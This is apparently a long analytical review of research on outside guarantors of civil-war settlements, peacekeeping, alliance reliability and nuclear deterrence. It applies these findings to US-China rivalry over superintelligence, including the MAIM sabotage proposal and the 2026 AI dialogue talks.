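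Disarming in small steps does not remove the danger, because one side eventually becomes unable to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. Even a plan that is 95% safe leaves a 5% risk of annihilation. The parties could set up joint institutions to protect both sides, but former enemies would run them at first. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements fighting white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said in 1977 that he would rather let the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament while the guerrillas controlled the army than the reverse.

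An outside power can protect both sides while they are weak, or at least ensure that attacking either one would do the attacker more harm than good. Walter predicted that parties would sign and carry out a treaty if they had such a guarantor, and would otherwise keep fighting.

### Forty-one civil wars

To test this, Walter collected the civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. She counted a war as settled only if the combatants had bargained over the terms, the opposition survived as a political force, and fighting did not resume for at least five years. She defined a guarantee as any outside power's promise to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty. The weakest kind was a foreign leader's public promise. A moderate guarantee had at least 500 foreign soldiers in place beforehand, and a strong one had at least 10,000.

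Eight of the 41 wars ended in a settlement by this definition. Outside powers had given guarantees in six wars, and all six ended in a settlement. Of the 35 wars without such guarantees, only those in Colombia (1958) and Yemen (1970) did.

The 35 wars without a guarantee are a weak comparison group, because most of them had no negotiations and so nothing to guarantee. Among the 17 wars with serious talks, all six with a guarantee reached a settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. If the six guarantees had been assigned at random among those 17 wars, the chance of all six going to wars that reached a settlement would have been about 1 in 440.

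Colombia and Yemen fit the theory better than they first appear to. Neither war pitted two organised partisan armies against each other. Small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for men before each large operation. In both wars, neither side could easily launch a surprise attack, so making peace did not involve a dangerous period of disarmament.

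Walter also tested the other explanations. Longer and deadlier wars were somewhat more likely to end in a settlement, but among the 17 wars with talks, neither the length of the war nor the death toll made any difference. She infers that suffering leads enemies to negotiate but doesn't make them carry out a deal. Once talks had begun, a military stalemate did make success more likely, though less strongly than guarantees did. Skilled mediators mattered little. Half of the eight settlements had no mediator, and Walter thinks diplomats such as Lord Carrington, who chaired the Rhodesia talks, get the credit for guarantees their governments provide.

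In seven of the wars, the rebels wanted autonomy or a state of their own. By Walter's argument, these wars should have been easier to settle, because partition would let both sides keep their armies and so never leave them defenseless. Yet only one of them, Sudan's, ended in a settlement, and the Sudanese chose a federation rather than partition. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up land because it would make them look weak to every other challenger. That is plausible, but if so, the fear of disarmament cannot be the only obstacle to dividing a country.

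### What makes a guarantor believable

Walter argues that a credible guarantor needs its own stake in the outcome, such as an alliance, investments or an old colonial tie. It must also be willing to use force and have enough of it to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. Finally, it must show its resolve in advance, usually by putting soldiers where an attacker would have to fight them. Britain, for example, sent about 1,200 Commonwealth troops to Rhodesia and stationed some of them in the camps where the guerrillas assembled. The troops could not have won a war, but an attack on the camps would have drawn Britain in. Mugabe later called their presence "really vital".

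The guarantor also has to stay. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after the outside forces left, and everyone had known roughly when that would happen. Walter advises guarantors to remain until the country has a new government and a new national army.

She does not think outside guarantors need to be neutral. Many people saw Britain as favouring the white Rhodesians, who were about 3% of the population, and in her view this helped the whites feel safe enough to sign. Partisan guarantors did great harm in Cyprus and at Donauwörth, but this is compatible with her finding because the effect depends on which side the guarantor favours. Favouring the weaker side can make up for its weakness, at least until the guarantor decides to conquer territory for it, while favouring the stronger side only adds to the weaker side's fear.

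Walter also noticed that the outside guarantee could be weak where the treaty gave each side substantial protection. In Sudan in 1972, the southern rebels had little more than the word of Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia that those who came home would be safe. But the agreement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's 1958 settlement provided little beyond a four-man cabinet divided between Muslims and Christians, but 14,000 American troops backed it.

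Such a trade-off would help rivals who cannot find a strong guarantor. But the evidence for it is thin, because Sudan is the only case with a weak guarantee. Walter does not believe good terms can replace a guarantor entirely. During Nigeria's civil war, the government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas. No outsider guaranteed the offer, so the Ibos did not trust it and fought on until they lost.

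### How long a settlement has to last

Walter's perfect record for guarantees depends on her counting a settlement as a success if peace holds for five years. Sudan's settlement met that standard but collapsed in 1983, after eleven years, when the president broke up the southern government that the treaty had created. Its guarantor, Haile Selassie, had lost his throne in 1974. The peace lasted another nine years without him, which supports Walter's view that a guarantor matters most during the transition. The case also shows that a party can still be tempted to break an agreement long after its guarantor is gone.

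Lebanon's 1976 settlement is a more doubtful success. A mainly Syrian force of about 30,000 was supposed to keep the peace, but within two years it was shelling Christian districts of Beirut. Israel invaded in 1978 and again in 1982, and the civil war lasted until 1990. The agreement does not seem to have ended the war for even five years.

| How the wars are counted | Settled with a guarantee | Settled without one |
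|---|---|---|
| All 41 wars | 6 of 6 | 2 of 35 |
| The 17 wars with negotiations | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 |
| The same 17, with Sudan and Lebanon (1976) as failures | 4 of 6 | 2 of 11 |

Guaranteed settlements still do better after the recoding, but chance alone would now produce a gap at least this large about one time in 14. For a reader who accepts both changes, the pattern is suggestive and the theory is persuasive, but together they fall well short of proof.

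Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, uses the Sudanese case to argue against any fixed cut-off for judging whether peace has lasted, and measures how long it lasts instead. In a later study, *Why peace endures*, Caplan and Hoeffler followed 205 spells of peace after civil conflicts that ended from 1990 onwards, including conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. They estimate that about two-thirds of the spells survived for five years but only half survived for twelve, so a five-year rule would miss the later failures.

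Guarantors also failed after 1990, when Walter's data end. Fortna lists nine cases in which war resumed after the United Nations had sent peacekeepers, including Angola after its 1991 agreement and Rwanda after its 1993 agreement. *Window for Peace* (Dwyer 2017) describes how West African states promised in 1998 to enforce a peace agreement in Guinea-Bissau. The rebel junta overthrew the president anyway, about six months after the signing.

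Walter could reply that these guarantors did not meet her conditions. The UN sent Angola a few hundred unarmed observers and withdrew most of its troops from Rwanda after the 1994 genocide began. The reply is fair, but it would be more convincing if researchers rated each guarantor's resolve before knowing the outcome. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by saying the promise was never credible.

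### Hazard ratios from 38 settlements

In *Stabilizing the Peace After Civil War* (2001), Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild estimated how different features of a negotiated settlement changed its risk of failure. They studied 38 such settlements, 14 of which failed within five years, and left out wars that ended in victory.

They reported that risk as a hazard ratio, the number by which a feature multiplies the danger that peace will fail at any given moment. A ratio of 0.5, for example, means that the feature halves the danger. The ratio was 0.02 for settlements with a third-party enforcer and 0.04 for settlements that gave a threatened group autonomy over its territory. Whether the war had been about identity or about politics and economics had no significant effect.

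If a settlement without an enforcer has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 41% chance of collapsing within five years. A hazard ratio of 0.5 would reduce this to 23%. A ratio of 0.02 would reduce it to about 1%, so that estimate, taken literally, means that an outside enforcer almost eliminates the risk of war.

The direction of the 2001 result is more reliable than its size. The model included at least seven variables, such as the length of the war and the nature of the previous government, so there were only about two failures for each effect it estimated. Statisticians often recommend about ten. When hardly any guaranteed settlements fail, one doubtful case can also change the estimate enormously. If one out of 20 such settlements had failed, recoding a second as a failure would double the estimated risk. Walter faced the extreme version of this problem because none of her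 guaranteed settlements had failed, and standard regression could not estimate an effect that appeared to be perfect.

In *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* (2006), Pearson, Lounsbery and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different list of wars, using a broader definition of civil conflict and including only settlements that had gone at least six months without both sides fighting. The benefit of territorial autonomy became much weaker, but third-party guarantors remained a strong predictor of lasting peace. This is somewhat surprising on Walter's theory, because disarmament is most dangerous in the first months, and excluding settlements that failed that early should make guarantors look less useful.

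### What peacekeepers add

Far more data exist on peacekeeping than on formal guarantees, though peacekeeping missions range from a few unarmed monitors to an army with orders to fight. In Fortna's simplest comparison, which covers 115 civil wars since 1944, fighting between the same parties resumed in 39% of wars with peacekeepers and 42% of those without. It resumed slightly more often in wars with UN missions than in wars with no peacekeepers.

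Peace tends to last after one side has won decisively, and the UN rarely sends peacekeepers to such places, so comparing all wars with and without peacekeepers can understate their effect. Fortna therefore looked separately at wars since the end of the Cold War that had no clear winner. War resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 with them. After controlling for other differences between the wars, she concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to stable peace. According to Caplan and Hoeffler, she estimated that peacekeeping in the 1990s reduced the risk of peace failing by about 50%, far less than the 98% implied by a hazard ratio of 0.02.

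In their own data, UN missions had no statistically significant effect across all cases. Missions did seem to help after a negotiated settlement, where the risk of renewed fighting was about a fifth of the risk without one. However, only 34 of the 205 spells of peace had a UN mission, and only 20 of those followed a settlement. Missions with a mandate to disarm fighters and return them to civilian life cut the risk by 69%, though this result was barely statistically significant. Walter would expect both findings, since they concern the kind of peace in which the parties have to lay down their arms.

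Caplan and Hoeffler also found that peace was 2.76 times as likely to break down at any moment after a settlement as after a victory. A settlement leaves all the rivals alive and able to fight, which is the outcome that rivals want when they hope to divide something.

Researchers still disagree about how well peacekeeping works. According to Caplan and Hoeffler, Walter's later work found little evidence that it made peace last longer and put more weight on whether the government was accountable to its people. Yet Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed numerous studies and reached a strongly favourable conclusion about peacekeeping, while acknowledging well-known problems with the missions and limits in the statistical work. They want researchers to study how and when peacekeeping works rather than whether it does.

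Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Ratner, who summarised the review for the magazine Inkstick, says scholars agree that peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians. But a mission could do that even as the agreement between the armed parties slowly broke down.

### Do guarantors choose the easy cases?

Guarantors are not assigned to wars at random. If outside powers promise help only when a peace already looks likely to last, their guarantees will seem more effective than they are, and if they go where the danger is greatest, their guarantees will seem less effective than they are.

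Fortna suspects that peacekeepers get the harder cases. Besides the pattern with decisive victories, she cites Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman's finding that the UN was more likely to intervene in wars with many deaths and less likely to intervene in countries with large armies. Dwyer found the opposite tendency in a study of formal guarantees in conflicts between 1989 and 2014. Outside powers were more likely to give a guarantee when they believed that the parties preferred a settlement to more fighting.

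The UN could easily be drawn to terrible wars in weak states and still prefer, among those wars, the ones whose fighters seem ready to stop. A simple comparison of wars with and without UN involvement could then overstate or understate the UN's effect, and it would be hard to say by how much.

Walter had anticipated the objection and addressed it in part by restricting her comparison to the 17 wars with talks. She also studied individual negotiations, reasoning that if guarantees made no difference, the parties would sign as soon as they had resolved their political disputes. Instead, they often settled the political issues first and then got stuck on security. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed to share power and form a joint army, and asked four countries for a peacekeeping force. Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the terms. Chad's factions agreed in 1979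 to dissolve their armies, but the African force meant to protect them did not arrive on time, and they were fighting again within months.

These cases show that the parties badly wanted guarantors, which is evidence for Walter's mechanism. They do not fully answer the objection, since Britain and Canada may have stayed out of Uganda because they expected the agreement to fail.

### Peace under outside pressure

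Some researchers think that outsiders can make peace less durable. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen, in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), studied ceasefires between states and found that those reached under third-party pressure were more likely to collapse. They draw on the bargaining theory of war, which holds that each side learns how strong the other is by fighting, and that the terms of a stable peace roughly match what each could expect from more fighting. If an outsider stops the war early, one side may still believe that it could have won. It accepts the terms while the pressure lasts and contests them when the outsider loses interest.

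Kyle Beardsley found something similar for mediation in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008). Mediated crises between states were more likely to end in an agreement and less likely to recur soon, but in the long run the risk of a new crisis was higher. Mediators who used threats and rewards had the worst long-run record, since the parties had signed partly to please or appease them. *Peacekeeping*, an essay in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, treats the hope that peacekeepers open the way to a wider settlement as mostly wishful thinking.

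Foreign states that took part in a war can also undermine the peace afterwards. Ogutcu-Fu's *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* examines agreements signed between 1985 and 2004. In two-thirds of the countries, several foreign states had intervened during the fighting. Peace lasted longer where the interveners' economic and political relations with the country improved afterwards, and ended sooner where only some interveners grew closer to it. Ogutcu-Fu reads these relations as a sign of how satisfied each intervener was with the agreement. A dissatisfied intervener can offer its former ally weapons and money to resume fighting. The measure is rough, because peace may itself increase trade.

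These criticisms do not refute Walter's claim that a guarantee helps only parties who already want to stop fighting, because the critics are mostly describing parties who do not. But a guarantor can often pressure reluctant parties into signing, and their agreement then looks the same as one between willing parties. A guarantor who has applied this pressure may have to stay for as long as the terms do not match the parties' relative strength.

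### Religious demands

Walter found that ethnic divisions made no difference to whether enemies could settle. A quarter of the wars in which ethnicity was central ended in a settlement, compared with 17% of the others. Religious wars settled less often, but there were so few cases that the result could easily be chance. Fortna reports that two studies found wars over identity more likely to resume, while two others, including the one by Hartzell and colleagues, found no significant difference.

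Walter sorted wars by whether the two sides belonged to different groups, which is not quite the same as whether they fought for opposed values. Isak Svensson's *Fighting with Faith* (2007) separates the two in conflicts between governments and rebels from 1989 to 2003. Religious differences between the parties did not affect the chances of a negotiated settlement. But a settlement was significantly less likely when either side had made explicitly religious demands, such as a state under religious law. Svensson argues that people who base a demand on a sacred tradition come to see the issue as indivisible.

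For rival value systems, the most worrying result in the literature is probably that a guarantor can protect people who have struck a bargain but can do little for those who think bargaining is wrong. Studies of how long settlements last largely leave out this second group, because they never reached a settlement. The favourable figures for guarantors therefore describe the more flexible rivals.

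### How often allies keep their promises

Outside a civil war, the closest thing to a guarantor is usually an ally that has promised to fight for the victim. In *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found that states honoured about half of the alliance commitments triggered by war between 1816 and 2003. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. For pacts that promised help to a member under attack, it was 41% over the whole period.

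Allies are probably more reliable than these figures suggest, because attackers prefer victims whose allies look unreliable, and the most convincing promises deter attack and so are never tested. Still, a party that relies on an alliance finds out whether its ally will keep the promise only once it is attacked. Walter's guarantors removed some of this doubt by having soldiers in place before anyone disarmed.

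### Rivals who keep their own forces

Walter's theory is about parties who have to give up their separate forces. She thinks this requirement is why civil wars end in negotiated settlements much less often than wars between states.

The gap between 55% and 20% does not prove this by itself. The figures describe how wars ended, not how long the peace lasted, and states that make peace also do not have to govern a country together. The seven separatist wars are another reason for caution, because the chance to keep two armies did not make those governments more willing to divide their territory.

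Some details of the settlements Walter studied nevertheless support her argument. In Nicaragua in 1989, the Sandinistas kept command of the army, and the Contra rebels were to get a fifth of the country as zones they could police themselves. White Rhodesians kept control of the air force. Walter found that demands to disarm generally made the parties more afraid, since each suspected the other of hiding weapons. Letting both sides keep weapons that the other could see made them more willing to carry out the terms.

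For rivals who want to divide the long-term future, the need for a guarantor therefore depends largely on what the agreement requires them to give up. In Forethought's example, the United States and China would each keep their own armed forces, and Walter's results give little reason to think they would need a guarantor merely to sign. If they instead merged their forces, or put their most capable AI systems under a single command, they would be in much the same position as Mugabe's guerrillas on their way to the assembly camps. They would then want an outside power strong enough to punish either of them. There may be no such power, and if there were, it might use its strength against them, as Russia did against Poland.

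Keeping an army helps only if the army could survive an attack. In Walter's account, the danger begins when a side can no longer defend itself alone, which in civil wars usually happens because it disarms. A rival's sudden lead in AI could leave a state just as helpless even if it kept all its weapons.

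## Mutual deterrence as a substitute

Rivals who keep their own forces can try to enforce agreements themselves, without a guarantor. Under mutual deterrence, each side refrains from attacking or cheating because the other can inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other this way for four decades without a common sovereign. Some writers on AI hope that similar deterrence could restrain powers close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

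### How a threat holds a division in place

Suppose two powers have split a territory evenly and one of them considers taking the rest. It will not attack if it expects retaliation that would make the attempt worse than keeping its half.

To deliver that blow, the victim needs a second-strike force, weapons that survive a surprise attack in large enough numbers to do serious harm. Weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground make matters worse, because their owner has to use them early or lose them. Both sides then have a reason to strike first, like Fearon's gunslingers.

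The victim also has to detect the breach and know who committed it. Radar can trace a ballistic missile back to its launch site, but investigators may never trace a computer virus to its maker. Detection doesn't help if it comes after the offender has gained a decisive advantage.

The response also has to be proportionate to the breach. Few people would believe that a power will start a nuclear war over 1% of its land, so a rival could take 1%, wait, and then take 1% of what remains. After 69 such thefts, the victim would have lost half its original land. Small breaches therefore need small penalties that the victim can impose quickly.

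The hardest part of deterrence is making the threat of retaliation believable. Once an attack has succeeded, retaliation would kill more people and recover nothing, so the attacker may gamble that the victim will not retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a power can threaten to start a confrontation that might get out of hand, without having to promise deliberate suicide. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its deaths would have made a wider war hard to avoid. Britain's small force in the Rhodesian assembly camps worked in the same way.

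### How much deterrence is enough

In Forethought's example of an even split of 10,000 units, deterrence has to keep the chance of a successful breach below about 92.5% for a power with logarithmic utility and below about 50% for one with linear utility.

Suppose a breach succeeds only if the attacker disables all of the victim's retaliatory forces, and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each one. If the victim has only one force, either kind of power would attack. A second, independent force cuts the chance of success to about 90%, which is enough to deter the logarithmic power. To deter the linear power, the victim would need 14 independent forces.

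These calculations assume that the forces fail independently. A sensor that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean would expose all of them at once, and 14 submarines would be worth little more than one. Keeping different kinds of force, such as submarines, bombers and buried missiles, gives some protection against a single technical advance like this.

Unequal terms are harder to protect. A power that receives 2,000 of the 10,000 units has less to lose from a gamble, so its threshold falls to about 82.5% if its utility is logarithmic and 20% if it is linear. Among powers with linear utility, each side's share has to stay close to its odds of winning, so any change in the odds is a reason to renegotiate or attack.

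Retaliation can also deter by reducing what an attacker gains from winning. A linear power that was certain to win would hold back only if it expected to lose half the prize in the process. That much is hard to destroy when most of the prize lies in the future. Forethought supposes that each power controls just 10 units today, so an attacker that lost everything it now owns would lose only a thousandth of the 10,000 units. Nuclear retaliation deters such a power mainly if it would kill the leaders or stop the survivors from ever reaching the new resources.

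### Two value systems and their arsenals

The Cold War was a contest between communist and liberal capitalist states, each expecting the other's system to disappear eventually. They had divided Europe by 1949, and the division held. The United States did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956 or when East Germany walled off West Berlin in 1961, and the Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe.

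Neither side had drawn a clear line outside Europe, and there the blocs fought through local allies in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, in wars that killed millions. Deterrence also didn't protect either value system from its own members. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 because its subjects rejected it and Moscow would no longer send troops to save it.

Having many nuclear weapons did not by itself make the balance secure. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers at their bases. From 1960 the United States put missiles on submarines, and both it and the Soviet Union buried others in hardened silos, so an attacker could no longer expect to destroy all of its opponent's weapons.

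Missile defence threatened to undo this because, although it looks defensive, it is most valuable to the side that strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and 100 reliable interceptors. A side that strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads can intercept the remaining 100. Against an undamaged force of 1,000, the same interceptors would stop only 100 warheads and let 900 through.

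The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Both governments agreed to leave most of their people undefended so that neither would be tempted to attack. Forethought concludes from this that parties to a future division might each want to keep a way of disabling the other's capabilities, even if that means leaving their own open to attack.

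The treaty is also a good example of rivals handling a breach without a judge. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow claimed it was for tracking spacecraft. Washington called it a violation and made its removal a condition of further arms agreements, but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. The dispute took six years, which both sides could tolerate because one radar could not decide a war.

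The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either party leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. Russia has since developed weapons meant to get past American defences.

### Near-misses and the yearly risk

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo readied before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down, though other accounts differ on how close he came to firing it. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation over a race to powerful AI, uses the crisis to warn that somebody always fails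 to get the message.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the sensors. That November, NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for an attack.

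Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2008 that the annual probability of a crisis like the one over Cuba leading to a world war was between 0.02% and 0.5%. In 2013, Anthony Barrett and colleagues modelled accidental war between the United States and Russia and produced a range of about 0.02% to 7% a year. The ranges are wide because it is hard to estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened.

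Even a small yearly risk of war matters if a division is meant to last. At 0.02% a year, the chance of at least one war is 2% over a century and 18% over a thousand years. At 0.5%, it is 39% over a century and more than 99% over a thousand years. The total risk stays limited only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk started at 0.5% and halved every decade, the chance of war over all future time would be about 10%. Deterrence could thus be tolerable until something safer replaces it, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

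### Did deterrence keep the peace?

John Lewis Gaddis argued in *The Long Peace* (1986) that nuclear weapons helped prevent war between the superpowers, as did the simplicity of a contest between two blocs and the satellites that let each side watch the other. John Mueller replied in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that two world wars had already made leaders unwilling to fight a third, and that the Soviet Union had little wish to conquer Western Europe.

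The absence of a great-power war since 1945 is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. Aaron Clauset (2018) compared this period with the record of wars between states since 1823. Long quiet periods are common enough in that record that the present one would have to last at least another century to clearly mark a change.

Individual crises are more informative than the long average. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both became more cautious as nuclear war came to seem possible, which is hard to explain on Mueller's account. But neither man was trying to win control of the entire future. Both had a great deal to lose and would have gained little from total victory, so they behaved like the logarithmic power in Forethought's example. Their restraint is much weaker evidence of how a linear power would behave.

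The most recent test came on 5 February 2026, when New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, though both governments said they were keeping to the limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe them for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump called instead for a new treaty. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side now has a legal duty to keep to the limits. They are restrained by the expectation that the other would match any build-up, and by whatever their satellites and spies can see.

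### What AI could do to second-strike forces

Advanced AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making retaliation less certain. *Against racing to AGI* describes how AI analysis of intelligence data might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missiles, while swarms of autonomous weapons might destroy command posts too quickly for anyone to respond. A rival that only suspected such abilities would still have reason to put its forces on hair-trigger alert. Faster military decisions would also leave less time for rivals to call each other, or for an officer to doubt a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

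Completely disarming a nuclear power would still be very difficult. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a state can keep its launch systems off any network, and that even exotic attacks would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. That is enough to deter a cautious government, but it might not deter a linear power with a decent chance of disarming its rival completely, or any government that believed its rival was about to disarm it.

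### Threatening the rival's AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter one another while dangerous AI is still being built, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would disable the project. It could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Knowing this, the rival would not make the bid.

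The main example of a trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. The paper recommends that states discuss such thresholds in advance, agree on ways to verify each other's activities, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack on them would kill fewer people.

The plan depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also stress that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on pre-emption. The saboteur acts before the rival has won, so it does not need forces that can survive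 defeat. It also does not have to admit responsibility, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is.

In Forethought's example, MAIM would lower the chance that a breach succeeds. But the thresholds of 92.5% and 50% apply only if failure ruins the offender, leaving it with a single unit. An offender that is only sabotaged may lose just the project. Critics at the research organisation RAND argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme under threat as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. The earlier calculation shows how serious this problem is for an even split.

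| Units left after a failed bid (out of 5,000) | Chance of success at which a logarithmic power tries | Chance at which a linear power tries |
|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 3% | 2% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 44% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 50% |

If a failed bid loses a power only 100 units, even a cautious power will make one with a 3% chance of success, and it can try again if it fails. To deter a power with logarithmic utility and a 50% chance of success, its rivals would have to take away half of what it owns, which requires punishment well beyond the data centre.

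*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and carried on at a slower pace. If sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to include wider attacks, which are much more likely to start a war.

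Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an aggressive state would lose more than the project itself. It would also have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, and it would reveal its intentions to everyone by ignoring warnings and smaller attacks. They doubt that a state would persist if it expected this. They also say that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence, because it can slow the bid and steer it towards less risky methods. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a state down, but MAIM would still need severe penalties for a failed attempt in order to hold rivals to a permanent division.

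### What a rival can see

Even a severe penalty is a poor deterrent if rivals can't tell when to impose it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised American officials, partly because better algorithms had reduced the hardware it needed. A state that watches only hardware could miss such a breakthrough. It could also mistake chips stockpiled to run a national cloud service for a bid to build superintelligence, and attack without cause. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise treats the difficulty of seeing the critical threshold as one of the main limits of the nuclear analogy.

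MIRI argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening unrelated assets until the rival lets inspectors in, which MIRI describes as a kind of blackmail.

Researchers also disagree over whether an intelligence recursion would give rivals enough warning. Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, fears that it could happen too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years. They also think that spies will supply a lot of information, since intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to watch foreign laboratories.

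The threshold may be blurred. Each new model speeds up AI research a little more than the last, so a state could approach full automation without taking an obvious step. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. No state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a response. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout and recognise it as an attack, while gradual gains in research speed include no single event that clearly crosses the threshold.

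### Escalation and what might come after

As laboratories improve their defences, a rival may no longer be able to sabotage them quietly and may have only missiles left. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this would be dangerously unstable, especially if one state suspects another of hiding a project in an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM adds warnings and intermediate steps. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war and does not claim to know which risk is greater.

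MAIM may be temporary. Better algorithms and chips, and methods for training a model across many sites, could eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target. MAIM's defenders accept a time limit and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

Some analysts doubt that mutual deterrence would arise at all. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are perhaps months apart. In a later review, Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather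 than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen. They are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a series of plausible steps can be unlikely overall.

Later proposals change who holds the threat or what it protects. Multi-sovereign deterrence would put most of the world's advanced computing power in a few jointly run facilities, which every member state could monitor and shut down. With more states watching, a secret bid is less likely to escape notice, but there are also more states that could order a shutdown by mistake. If each of ten members had a 1% chance a year of acting on false evidence, a false shutdown would happen about once a decade.

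Other proposals aim to reduce what an attacker can gain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, borrow from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience works against MAIM, which requires data centres to remain easy to damage. In the nuclear case, governments could protect their retaliatory missiles while leaving their cities exposed. But an advanced data centre is both the source of a state's power and the target its rival wants to be able to threaten, so protecting it alarms the rival even as it reassures the owner.

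### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to face this problem, have begun to discuss it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

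Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month to advance the dialogue, with another summit likely in Miami in December. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

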